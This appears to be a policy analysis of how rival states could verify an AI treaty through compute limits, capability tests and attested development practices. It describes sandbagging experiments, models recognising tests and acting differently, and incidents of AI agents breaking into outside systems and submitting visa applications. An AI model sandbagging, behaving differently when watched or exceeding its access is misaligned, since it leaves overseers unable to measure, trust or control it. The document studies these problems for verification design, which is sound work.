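The low-technology alternative is a building that both states control. Harack and colleagues include a mutually verified data centre in their plans, where computers could run checks without exposing either side's secrets. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors there could also retrain a model or study its internal workings, which is difficult in an enclave that accepts only code approved in advance. The inspectors would still need fingerprints of the model from the sites where it normally runs, because the prover could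 bring a different model to the building.

The prover could also submit a weak model for testing and keep a stronger one undeclared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors cannot rule out facilities with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively conceals them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look for economic or military results that the declared models could not have produced. But they say that AI development and cyber operations may be hard to detect, and the two states want to prevent the first. A limit on scores therefore still depends on accounting for the chips.

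### Sandbagging

Developers normally want their models to score well. Under a treaty, a state close to the limit would want a low score, and its developers could train a model to underperform. A model might also underperform without anyone intending it, if it had learned that a high score leads to restrictions.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. At AISI, one team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on certain tests and three were honest, though two of the honest ones had distracting habits such as switching languages. A second team had 160 hours of working time to identify the sandbaggers by questioning the models, reading their answers and examining their internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and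 declared one of the sandbaggers the only model fit for release. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

This is less of a problem for a treaty, because a verifier needs the true score and does not have to prove an intention to cheat. When the researchers trained the two sandbagging models on a single correct solution to a task from the test, both recovered their full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models, which made the sandbagging models harder to identify but is useful for measuring the most a model can do. Training on different tasks from those in the test did not work.

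The result comes from only two sandbagging models, both based on the same original model, and from tests with clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that sandbag because of their own goals may be harder to restore. If a task is beyond human experts, there may be nobody to write the correct solution. The method also requires the prover to let a rival train its model, which gives the rival far more access than questions and signed answers would.

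### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

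Some of this apparent skill may come from how the records were chosen. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in the ratings of real use depended on which AI system had produced the record, and they could only partly correct for this. They also measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on that recognition unasked. There is some evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, but that experiment did not concern deliberate failure on capability tests.

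Testers often look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but these signs can be misleading. The same paper reports AISI's results for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. Yet unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% of cases to 2.3%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often.

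*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. Treaty inspectors might face the same problem, so the parties would have to decide in advance whether a state may keep using a model that nobody can assess.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Car regulators also limited an output, exhaust emissions, and measured it under standard conditions. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that reduced emissions when it detected the official laboratory test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the company's models on ordinary roads with portable instruments and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 and said that about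 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Outsiders exposed the cheating by measuring the cars' emissions in normal use. Better laboratory instruments would not have exposed it, because the existing ones were already accurate. The European Union added road tests in 2017. It first let new models emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later about 1.5 times, to allow for the error of portable instruments.

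A verifier could likewise compare an AI model's test scores with a random sample of the model's ordinary work, but getting that sample would be difficult. Anyone could obtain a Volkswagen and drive it, whereas a state can keep its research model on its own computers. To make the comparison, a rival would need to see records of real research, which would reveal much more than a test would.

### Which dangers can be tested?

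Hacking is among the easier abilities to test, because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. For example, AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, awards points for 32 separate steps. The results still depend on how closely the simulated network resembles a defended one. Testers can score some AI research similarly, but short programming tasks could miss some of the abilities that make an automated researcher dangerous, such as choosing promising questions.

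A model's ability to help with biological weapons is harder to test, because nobody can safely carry out the harmful act. Testers use expert questions and harmless laboratory work instead, and then have to judge how much the model would help a particular group. Scher and Thiergart add that some risks arise from a model's interactions with the world and are very hard to evaluate in advance.

Several groups have proposed red lines, limits that no AI system should cross. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on five. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and former officials asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The table takes the five from Beijing and adds what a verifier would need:

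| Red line | Possible test | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval | Copying and AI research tasks in a closed system | Whether a person approved a real case |
| Substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | Expert questions and harmless laboratory work | How much the help adds to what a group can already do |
| Autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious harm | Attacks on simulated networks | How well the model would do against real defences |
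| Unduly increasing its own power | Staged situations with an opportunity to do so | Whether it behaves the same way elsewhere |
| Consistently misleading developers or regulators about the other four | Comparing its answers with other evidence of its abilities | Whether the testers have been misled too |

The second and third come closest to limits on ability, which testers can examine before release. The fourth concerns conduct, so a model fully capable of the forbidden act could undermine the result by recognising the test and refraining. The fifth is circular, because a model that had crossed that line could also pass the tests for the others.

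Even when a red line is easier to test, the two states must still agree on the tasks and on the score that counts as a violation. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that from China's perspective an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. Washington, in turn, is little reassured by a safety pledge without outside checks. Dong calls for continuous, independent tests that rivals design together, and expects continued disagreement over where to draw the red lines and where the test data should come from.

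## Can an agreement rest on attested development practices?

An agreement could let developers build any model they like, with no limits on computing power or test scores, provided they follow agreed steps and can show that they did. The parties might promise to test each model before anyone uses it, keep it off the open internet during development, protect its weights from theft and report serious incidents. They might also require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

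A verifier cannot watch all of this, so it has to rely on attestations, which are statements about what someone did, backed by a person, an auditor or a cryptographic signature from hardware. The process clause for the two rival states depends on attestations because it requires a named person to approve every AI training experiment and lets an auditor read the records.

### From a company's word to a chip's signature

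A developer's own word is the weakest evidence. In a November 2026 essay on slowing AI down, Anthropic's chief executive called a six-week delay to the company's next model "very substantial" (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz 2026) describes it as a delay in training. A rival government can see when the model comes out, but not when its training stopped and started.

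An outside auditor can compare the developer's account with its records. The usefulness of this check depends on how long the auditor stays and what the developer must disclose. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that works on auditing standards, has proposed four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that should withstand deliberate deception. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It also wants auditors to examine how a company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. Two rival states would need a level close to the highest, because each would expect the other to deceive it.

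Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking claims about development practices, since staff know things that never reach the records. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the value of interviews depends on whether accomplices can lie without being caught, and better lie detectors would be open to abuse. Interviewers can choose whom to question and compare separate accounts of the same week, whereas whistleblower programmes rely on someone coming forward. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a breach. That would discourage stalling, but obstruction doesn't always mean that a state is hiding a violation. American officials once misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as proof that it had weapons.

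Signed chip logs, once they are ready, could show that specific code ran on specific weights at a specific time, without relying on anyone's memory or honesty.

| Evidence | What a verifier can learn | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | What the developer says it did | The developer lies or leaves something out |
| Outside audit | Whether the records match the report | The developer picks the auditor or withholds records |
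| Interviews | Whether separate accounts agree | Staff rehearse their answers or fear punishment |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that nobody wrote down | Few people know, and they stay loyal |
| Records signed by chips | Which code and weights ran, and when | Someone steals the signing key or uses other chips |

Evidence lower in the table is harder to fake but often covers less. For example, a signed log can prove that a safety test ran on a given day, but it can't show whether anyone read the results. An inspector would have to learn that from an engineer.

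A signature that fails to match is also hard to interpret. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that the cause could be cheating, a random memory error or faulty checking software. Suppose a verifier compares 10,000 signatures a year and one in 2,000 fails by accident. An honest state would then produce about five mismatches a year. If the verifier treats each one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it ignores them, it can miss real cheating. The article therefore recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

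### Which practices leave a trace?

Some promises are about events with a date, which a record can capture. Others require someone to decide whether a developer did a thing well. Most practices combine the two:

| Practice | What an inspector can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Dated results for a model with a known fingerprint | Whether the tests were demanding enough |
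| Waiting before use | The filing date and the date of first use | What counts as use |
| Containment | Network settings and traffic records | Whether the barriers would hold against this model |
| Protecting the weights | Access logs and the results of trial break-ins | Whether a skilled state could still get in |
| Reporting incidents | The time between an event and the report | Whether the event was serious enough to report |
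| Safety case | That a document existed before release | Whether its argument is sound |

The process clause has the same weakness. An auditor can easily find an experiment without a signature. But suppose a company runs 3,000 experiments a day, many of them started by AI agents, and has ten people to approve them. In an eight-hour day, each approver has 96 seconds per experiment. Every experiment would have a signature, but hardly anyone would have considered whether an experiment was dangerous.

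The parties could require approval only for the largest experiments, which would give people time to think. But the parties would have to agree on a size limit, and much of the research that makes models more efficient uses small experiments.

### A waiting period before internal use

A rule about dates needs much less judgement. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes barring developers from using a new model version internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after they file its fingerprint with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90 as models develop problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together.

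Changing a single weight changes a model's fingerprint, so a developer that files a fingerprint on 1 March cannot later pass off a newer model as the one whose waiting period began that day. With a 60-day wait, staff could start using the original model on 30 April.

The auditor already has the filing date and only needs to determine whether anyone used the model before its waiting period ended. Ideally, each chip would record the fingerprint of the model it ran, and the auditor could then check a random sample of internal requests. If one request in a thousand went to a model still in its waiting period, checking 3,000 requests would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. For now, the auditor would have to rely on interviews and the company's own logs. Neither method would detect use of the model on chips the company had not declared.

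Even this rule requires some judgement. It applies once any version in a model family is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait, so the parties need a capability test to decide what it covers. They also have to define safety testing. If staff ask a new model to write better software for testing its successors, they could call this safety work, but the same software might help them improve the successors.

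annawang would also let the auditor release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a harmful model already causing damage. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or cancel the exception. Within one country this seems sensible. Between rivals, each government would have to accept that the other could declare an emergency and start using its best model.

The proposal lets developers continue training during the wait. If it stopped them, annawang argues, they would set aside fewer versions for testing, and unused improvements in method would pile up until training resumed. But allowing training to continue also limits how much the rule slows research. A developer could save a version every day and file its fingerprint immediately. After the first 60 days, staff would get a new version every day, each 60 days old.

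Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the delay, proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new frontier model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put this into the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development:

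| Wait before internal research use | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic has promised | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

The delay is longer than a single wait because slower research at one stage holds up the next. It is still far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slowing down might provide, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on a speculative model of events that have not happened, but the reason the effect is small does not depend on the exact numbers.

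A longer lag would do more. annawang cites a suggestion by the AI Futures Project that only AI systems trained at least nine months ago should assist AI research. elifland and romeo also consider a freeze, which would forbid AI research from using any model above a chosen level of ability. A freeze comes closer to what the two rival states want, but the verifier would have to measure each model's ability with error-prone capability tests instead of checking when it was trained.

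The wait by itself does not require a good result. A developer could find a serious problem on day 9 and deploy the model on day 11, unless another rule prevented it. The wait is most useful for giving testers time, but 10 days may be too short even for that. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The longest period of outside access documented in that survey for a recent model was four weeks, for GPT-5 in 2025, which only just meets the European figure. The evaluator METR received the model on 10 July, four weeks before release, and actively tested it for three of those weeks.

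Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would add the condition that a company must release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build the next one (Patel, 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*). A rival could easily confirm a public release, and millions of users would find problems that a small team had missed. The release would also give the rival, and anyone planning an attack, access to the model before its developers could use it for research. Two states that feared each other's strongest models would probably not accept that.

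### What governments and companies already require

The broadest promise in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking, and an internal team confirms that the monitoring works. An external auditor assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

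In December the companies agreed that by the 31st each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors will therefore start work a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to audit, and they have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

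The government's AI task force has also asked for incident reports. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. By mid-October it had told AI companies to report such behaviour, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Several laws go further because they are binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance around the world. California does not require an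 outside audit, but Illinois does. The law firm Morrison Foerster called Illinois's 2026 law the first in any state to require such audits annually.

| Scheme | Main duties | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, audit, board oversight | An auditor that the company hires | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
| California | Published framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | State officials, using the company's reports | Incidents within 15 days |
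| New York | Published framework, incident reports | State officials, using the company's reports | From January 2027, incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Published framework, incident reports, audit | An independent auditor | Law from January 2027, yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Risk assessment, security, outside evaluation in many cases | The European Commission and evaluators | Before release, with serious incidents reported in 2 to 15 days |

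The European code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

Most of these schemes still rely heavily on what the company chooses to report. A written framework also does not stop a model from escaping. Although OpenAI and Anthropic had both published frameworks, in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, and Anthropic's Claude models reached other organisations' systems from test environments.

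Those incidents occurred during testing, which a waiting period would exempt. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned that internal use could be dangerous and that merely storing a powerful model creates a risk of theft. *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes holding models back from the public unless companies also delay development and internal use. Otherwise, the gap between what developers have and what outsiders can examine grows.

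Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. The evaluators could see whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Anthropic has begun to let such evaluators in, and Amodei wants the law to require them, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's version will amount to meaningful oversight. Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily, so it could withdraw it.

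### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to supply the judgement that a checklist lacks. The developer states a claim, such as "staff can use this model for research without losing control of it", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The developer may argue that the model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. As models become more capable, the first argument fails and the developer has to rely on the others, which are harder to support.

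OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September 2026, when a research model gained limited internet access, and introduced safety cases in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI both makes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

It is hard for outsiders even to tell which system the argument is about. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compares this with ordinary software. Operating systems often have reproducible builds, in which each component has a fingerprint that others can recalculate. With an AI model, outsiders cannot confirm that the tested system is the one in use, or that the published record of the tests is complete. Fingerprints could solve the first problem,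 as they could for capability tests, but they would help less with the second, because a developer could file ten test records and leave out an eleventh.

A verifier would also have to check that the developer kept to the safety case after release. If the safety case depends on a monitor that reads every answer, every copy of the model needs that monitor. Scher and Thiergart think this is difficult to check because the verifier must know about all the inference. They suggest securing the weights inside a data centre and watching it closely. They regard international approval of safety cases as close to an ideal system, but they use limits on training compute as their example because so little is known about how to show that advanced AI is safe.

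Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft type the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the manufacturer had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The Ministry of Defence and an independent adviser had both accepted the work, so an inspector who checked only that a properly signed safety case existed would have approved it.

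### Do auditors tell the truth?

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested whether different rules would make the reports more honest.

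Their experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers later repeated a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%, which would mean the auditors missed at least 52 of every 59 violators. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

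Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups also reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system, so the rules mattered more than the honesty of individual auditors. These plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. More truthful reports therefore changed what plants did, especially the dirtiest ones.

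The Accord resembles Gujarat's old system in that each AI company will hire its own auditor. Governments could copy Gujarat's new system by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the tests. The experiment does not show which of these changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced several together.

How well the result would carry over to AI is also uncertain. A second auditor can easily measure smoke from the same chimney or repeat a test on a model with the same fingerprint, but may disagree in good faith with the first about whether a safety case is convincing. The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave owners a reason to care about the reports, while no authority has that kind of power over two rival states.

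If rival states sent auditors to each other, the auditors would probably be biased toward finding violations, unlike auditors paid by a factory, who have a reason to miss them. The two states would then need evidence that a third party could re-measure, or they would argue about the auditors' motives after every finding.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Governments sometimes let a company's own staff check its work because the regulator has too few experts. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers appoint employees to certify parts of a design on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays the employees it appoints, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA.

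Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the certification documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

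Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

A committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and its analysis rated a delay of over 10 seconds as potentially catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 survey of employees in this role, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

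The warning was therefore in the company's records years before the crashes, but it had to pass through people whose employer wanted the aircraft approved. AI companies' internal safety teams are in a similar position. An embedded evaluator is more likely to report bad news because someone else pays them, but they may still depend on the company for continued access.

American regulators had used delegation for decades while flying became much safer, so one case does not prove that it always fails. But the crashes also made other governments trust American certificates less. Countries had usually followed the FAA's lead on American aircraft, yet China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did.

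### Practices between rival states

A rule on development practices, like a limit on test scores, does not become weaker when someone finds a more efficient training method. It can also cover theft, accidents and misuse, which a cap on computing operations does not address directly. A state can accept such a rule without giving up its strongest models, so it is probably easier to agree on.

The parties could even write rules about how their models behave. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. This could matter if AI agents did most of the research, leaving few people who could be interviewed or become whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart think designing such systems is probably feasible for current AI with a few years of work, but may be extremely hard for much more capable AI.

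The main weakness is that good practices don't limit what a model can do. Both states could file every fingerprint, wait 60 days, run every test and report every incident, and each could still end up with a model that can do AI research unaided. To prevent that, the agreement must specify which test results stop a project. In an example from Baker and colleagues, developers must test how much a model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looks unmanageable, they must reduce it and test again before large-scale use. But such a rule depends on the accuracy of the test, so it has the same problems as an output limit.

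Inspecting development practices would also be more intrusive than checking a limit on computing. To judge whether a model's containment is adequate, an auditor needs to know how the containment works and where it is weak, and a rival's intelligence service would want the same information. Test results on hacking or weapons would show what the model could do in a conflict, and a safety case might put all of this in one document. The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention shows that a promise about conduct may be worth little without inspectors, but here the inspectors would be asking for some of the most sensitive information a state has.

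The waiting period requires much less disclosure. A fingerprint and a date reveal how often a developer saves new versions, but not how good those versions are or how they work. The two states could start exchanging fingerprints before they had agreed on any inspections. The filings would not yet prove that anyone had waited, but each state would already hold a dated list of the other's declared models. If inspectors or chip records later became available, it could ask why a model found in use was not on the list.

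## How do the three compare, and what does combining them achieve?

None of the three bases does well on every test:

| Basis | Measurability | Gaming | Risk tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (input) | Good for large runs, because inspectors can count chips and the total builds up over months. Poor for small groups of chips and smuggled ones. | Moderate problem. A large total is hard to hide, but developers can divide a run, distil an older model or use more computing at inference. | Fair at first, but worse every year as better methods get more ability from the same computing. |
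| Test scores (output) | Poor. The model has to exist before anyone can test it, and a different scaffold can move its score by 28 points. | Serious problem. The owner wants a low score and can train the model to fail or submit a weaker one. | Good where a computer can check the result, as in hacking. Weaker for biological weapons and for judgement in research. |
| Practices (process) | Good for dates and fingerprints. Poor for the quality of a safety review. | Serious problem. People can sign approvals without reading them, and companies can choose lenient auditors. | Indirect. Good practices reduce theft and accidents but put no ceiling on what a model can do. |

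Compute is clearly the easiest of the three to measure, but depending on what the parties want the agreement to do, they may care more about how closely a measure tracks the danger than about how exact it is.

### Which basis suits which aim?

Halting the training of stronger models requires an input limit of zero, which is also the simplest limit to verify. The AI Futures Project recommends a halt only as a stopgap. It thinks the US government could impose one at home with almost no preparation, but that rival states acting in a hurry might have to switch off most of their chips. It proposes a mechanism called "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the overhang of chips that a long halt would build up.

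An input limit also suits a slowdown, which can tolerate small errors. But a cap at a fixed share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when the risks are greater and stronger models could help with safety research. A rule that only older models may do AI research has more effect at that later stage, so elifland and romeo would combine it with the cap, which has a more immediate effect. They are answering Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and would rather restrict internal use than move computing.

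If the aim is to release models only after testing, the parties need agreed tests and a dated record of the results. The verifier can examine a released model by becoming a customer, which is much easier than inspecting a laboratory but doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally.

Verifying development practices is probably enough for simple reassurance. Two governments that mainly fear accidents could exchange fingerprints, incident reports and testing methods without opening their data centres to inspectors. The United States and China began to discuss such exchanges in September 2026.

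The AI Futures Project would ideally limit the risk itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1% a month. Even this adds up quickly. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total would be:

1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup> ≈ 42%

The project accepts a figure of about this size because, in the same example, it puts the risk at 75% if development continues at full speed. A limit on risk itself would track the danger more closely than a limit on any proxy, but rivals could hardly enforce it. The project warns that if an assessor favours one side, nobody can prove it.

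The two states fear a model that can do AI research unaided, so they want a lasting ban on that ability. Only the output clause names it, but the input clause is the better main rule because it can stop a training run before the model exists. Test scores can then show whether the limit, N, is still low enough. If a model trained with a fifth of N does unexpectedly well on research tasks, the two states should lower N. The AI Futures Project recommends adjusting its compute shares in the same way. When scores are used this way, a mistaken one leads to a badly set limit, which the parties can correct, rather than a false accusation.

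### Does every rule need compute accounting?

In November 2026 Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argued that nearly every rule for slowing AI needs compute accounting, even a rule that only demands safeguards. The argument has three premises:

1. A rule that demands safeguards must also restrict developers who lack them, for example by forbidding large training runs until the safeguards are ready.
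2. A developer can break the restriction on chips that nobody monitors, or by misreporting what the monitored chips do.
3. To rule out both, auditors need to know how many chips each company has and how it uses them.

Lifland applies this to a waiting period before internal use, which looks like a rule about dates. Auditors would have to confirm that no internal job runs the restricted model, which requires telling internal jobs from customers' jobs. They would also have to account for all the chips and make sure that no model outside the company is doing its research. Lifland exempts only rules as extreme as switching the chips off, and rates the project's confidence in these arguments as medium.

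Within one country, a rule on safeguards does not always need a restriction on computing to enforce it. The European Commission can fine a developer that skips a required test, regardless of how the developer uses its chips. Rival states have no such authority above them. If one state's developers lack the safeguards, the other will want their work to stop and will want to verify that it has. Lifland's first premise is therefore stronger between states than within one.

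Dean and Larsen make a more cautious version of the argument. They observe that some safeguards slow AI by making developers use their computing less efficiently. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests, for example, requiring developers to keep their models' written reasoning open to monitoring. A developer could obey this rule on the chips that auditors see and use other chips to train a more efficient model whose reasoning nobody can read. Dean and Larsen call accounting "highly desirable" for such safeguards and treat it as plainly necessary only for limits on computing. Their claim seems better supported, because interviews and intelligence work can also expose a hidden project.

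Accounting also catches forbidden work only if it needs many chips. Suppose a company with a million H100s secretly uses 1,000 of them to run a model that is still in its waiting period. The model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, so each token takes about 10<sup>11</sup> operations. Even at 10% utilisation, the chips could produce a million tokens a second, enough for 10,000 copies of the model to write 100 tokens a second each. But 1,000 chips are only 0.1% of the company's total, well below the auditing error of about 6% that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve. Accounting good enough for a slowdown could therefore miss thousands of copies of a forbidden model doing AI research.

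A complete count of chips would not show what the chips were used for, either. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that one could count everything an AI company does as capability research. That definition would be easy to apply and hard to evade, but it would exempt no computing for safety research or outside users. Their narrower definition deliberately errs towards counting harmless work. It also treats work that needs little computing as negligible, which is risky if, as Barnett's catalogue suggests, researchers can find important improvements on a few chips.

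The argument weakens as the rule gets simpler. If all chips must be off, auditors have to find them but don't have to ask how anyone uses them. Baker and colleagues conclude that the same is true of a cap on the computing power a state may own, because the verifier only has to rule out undeclared chips. Harack and colleagues think that strict control of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful.

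Some rules require an action instead of forbidding one. If a state promises to give others access to a named model, the others only need to confirm that the answers come from that model. If it promises access to its best model, they also need to know that the state is not hiding a better one, which again requires checking for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list both promises among the rules that states might want to verify.

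The argument also largely does not apply to rules on public release, because anyone can see which models are on sale. A verifier who finds an untested model on the market has identified a violation without needing to count chips. Baker and colleagues caution that checks on public products would miss private uses, including cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unsafe research.

Accounting also matters less if the parties have little to gain from cheating. In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's formula, a secret effort cost 0.2 in each period and had a 10% chance of bringing an advantage of 10. If the advantage were only 2, the expected gain would be 0.95 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.19. This is less than the cost, so the state would have no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. Parties may likewise have little to gain from breaking a promise to warn each other about accidents.

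Countries may not want to keep to a limit on the most capable models, especially if they are behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It calls for the United States to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. A government that signed under such pressure might have more reason to cheat than one that joined willingly, so the verifier would need to be better at detecting violations.

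### Compute first, then tests, then practices

Several proposals use the three bases in sequence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which development above a compute threshold would trigger close oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

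The compute threshold determines how many models the auditors have to examine. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal would have governments meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while Heim and Koessler suggested revisions as often as every couple of months. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, a threshold revised annually will be ten times too high just before each revision, while one revised every two months will never be more than about 1.5 times too high.

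A harder problem for the proposed treaty is who runs the tests. Scholefield and colleagues expect that national institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so governments would have to accept each other's results. This may work among allies, but between rivals it would put each government in charge of judging its own developers. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China also had no single official institute, although five organisations together did similar work. The two states in the running example would need joint tests in a building that both control, or proofs that neither could forge.

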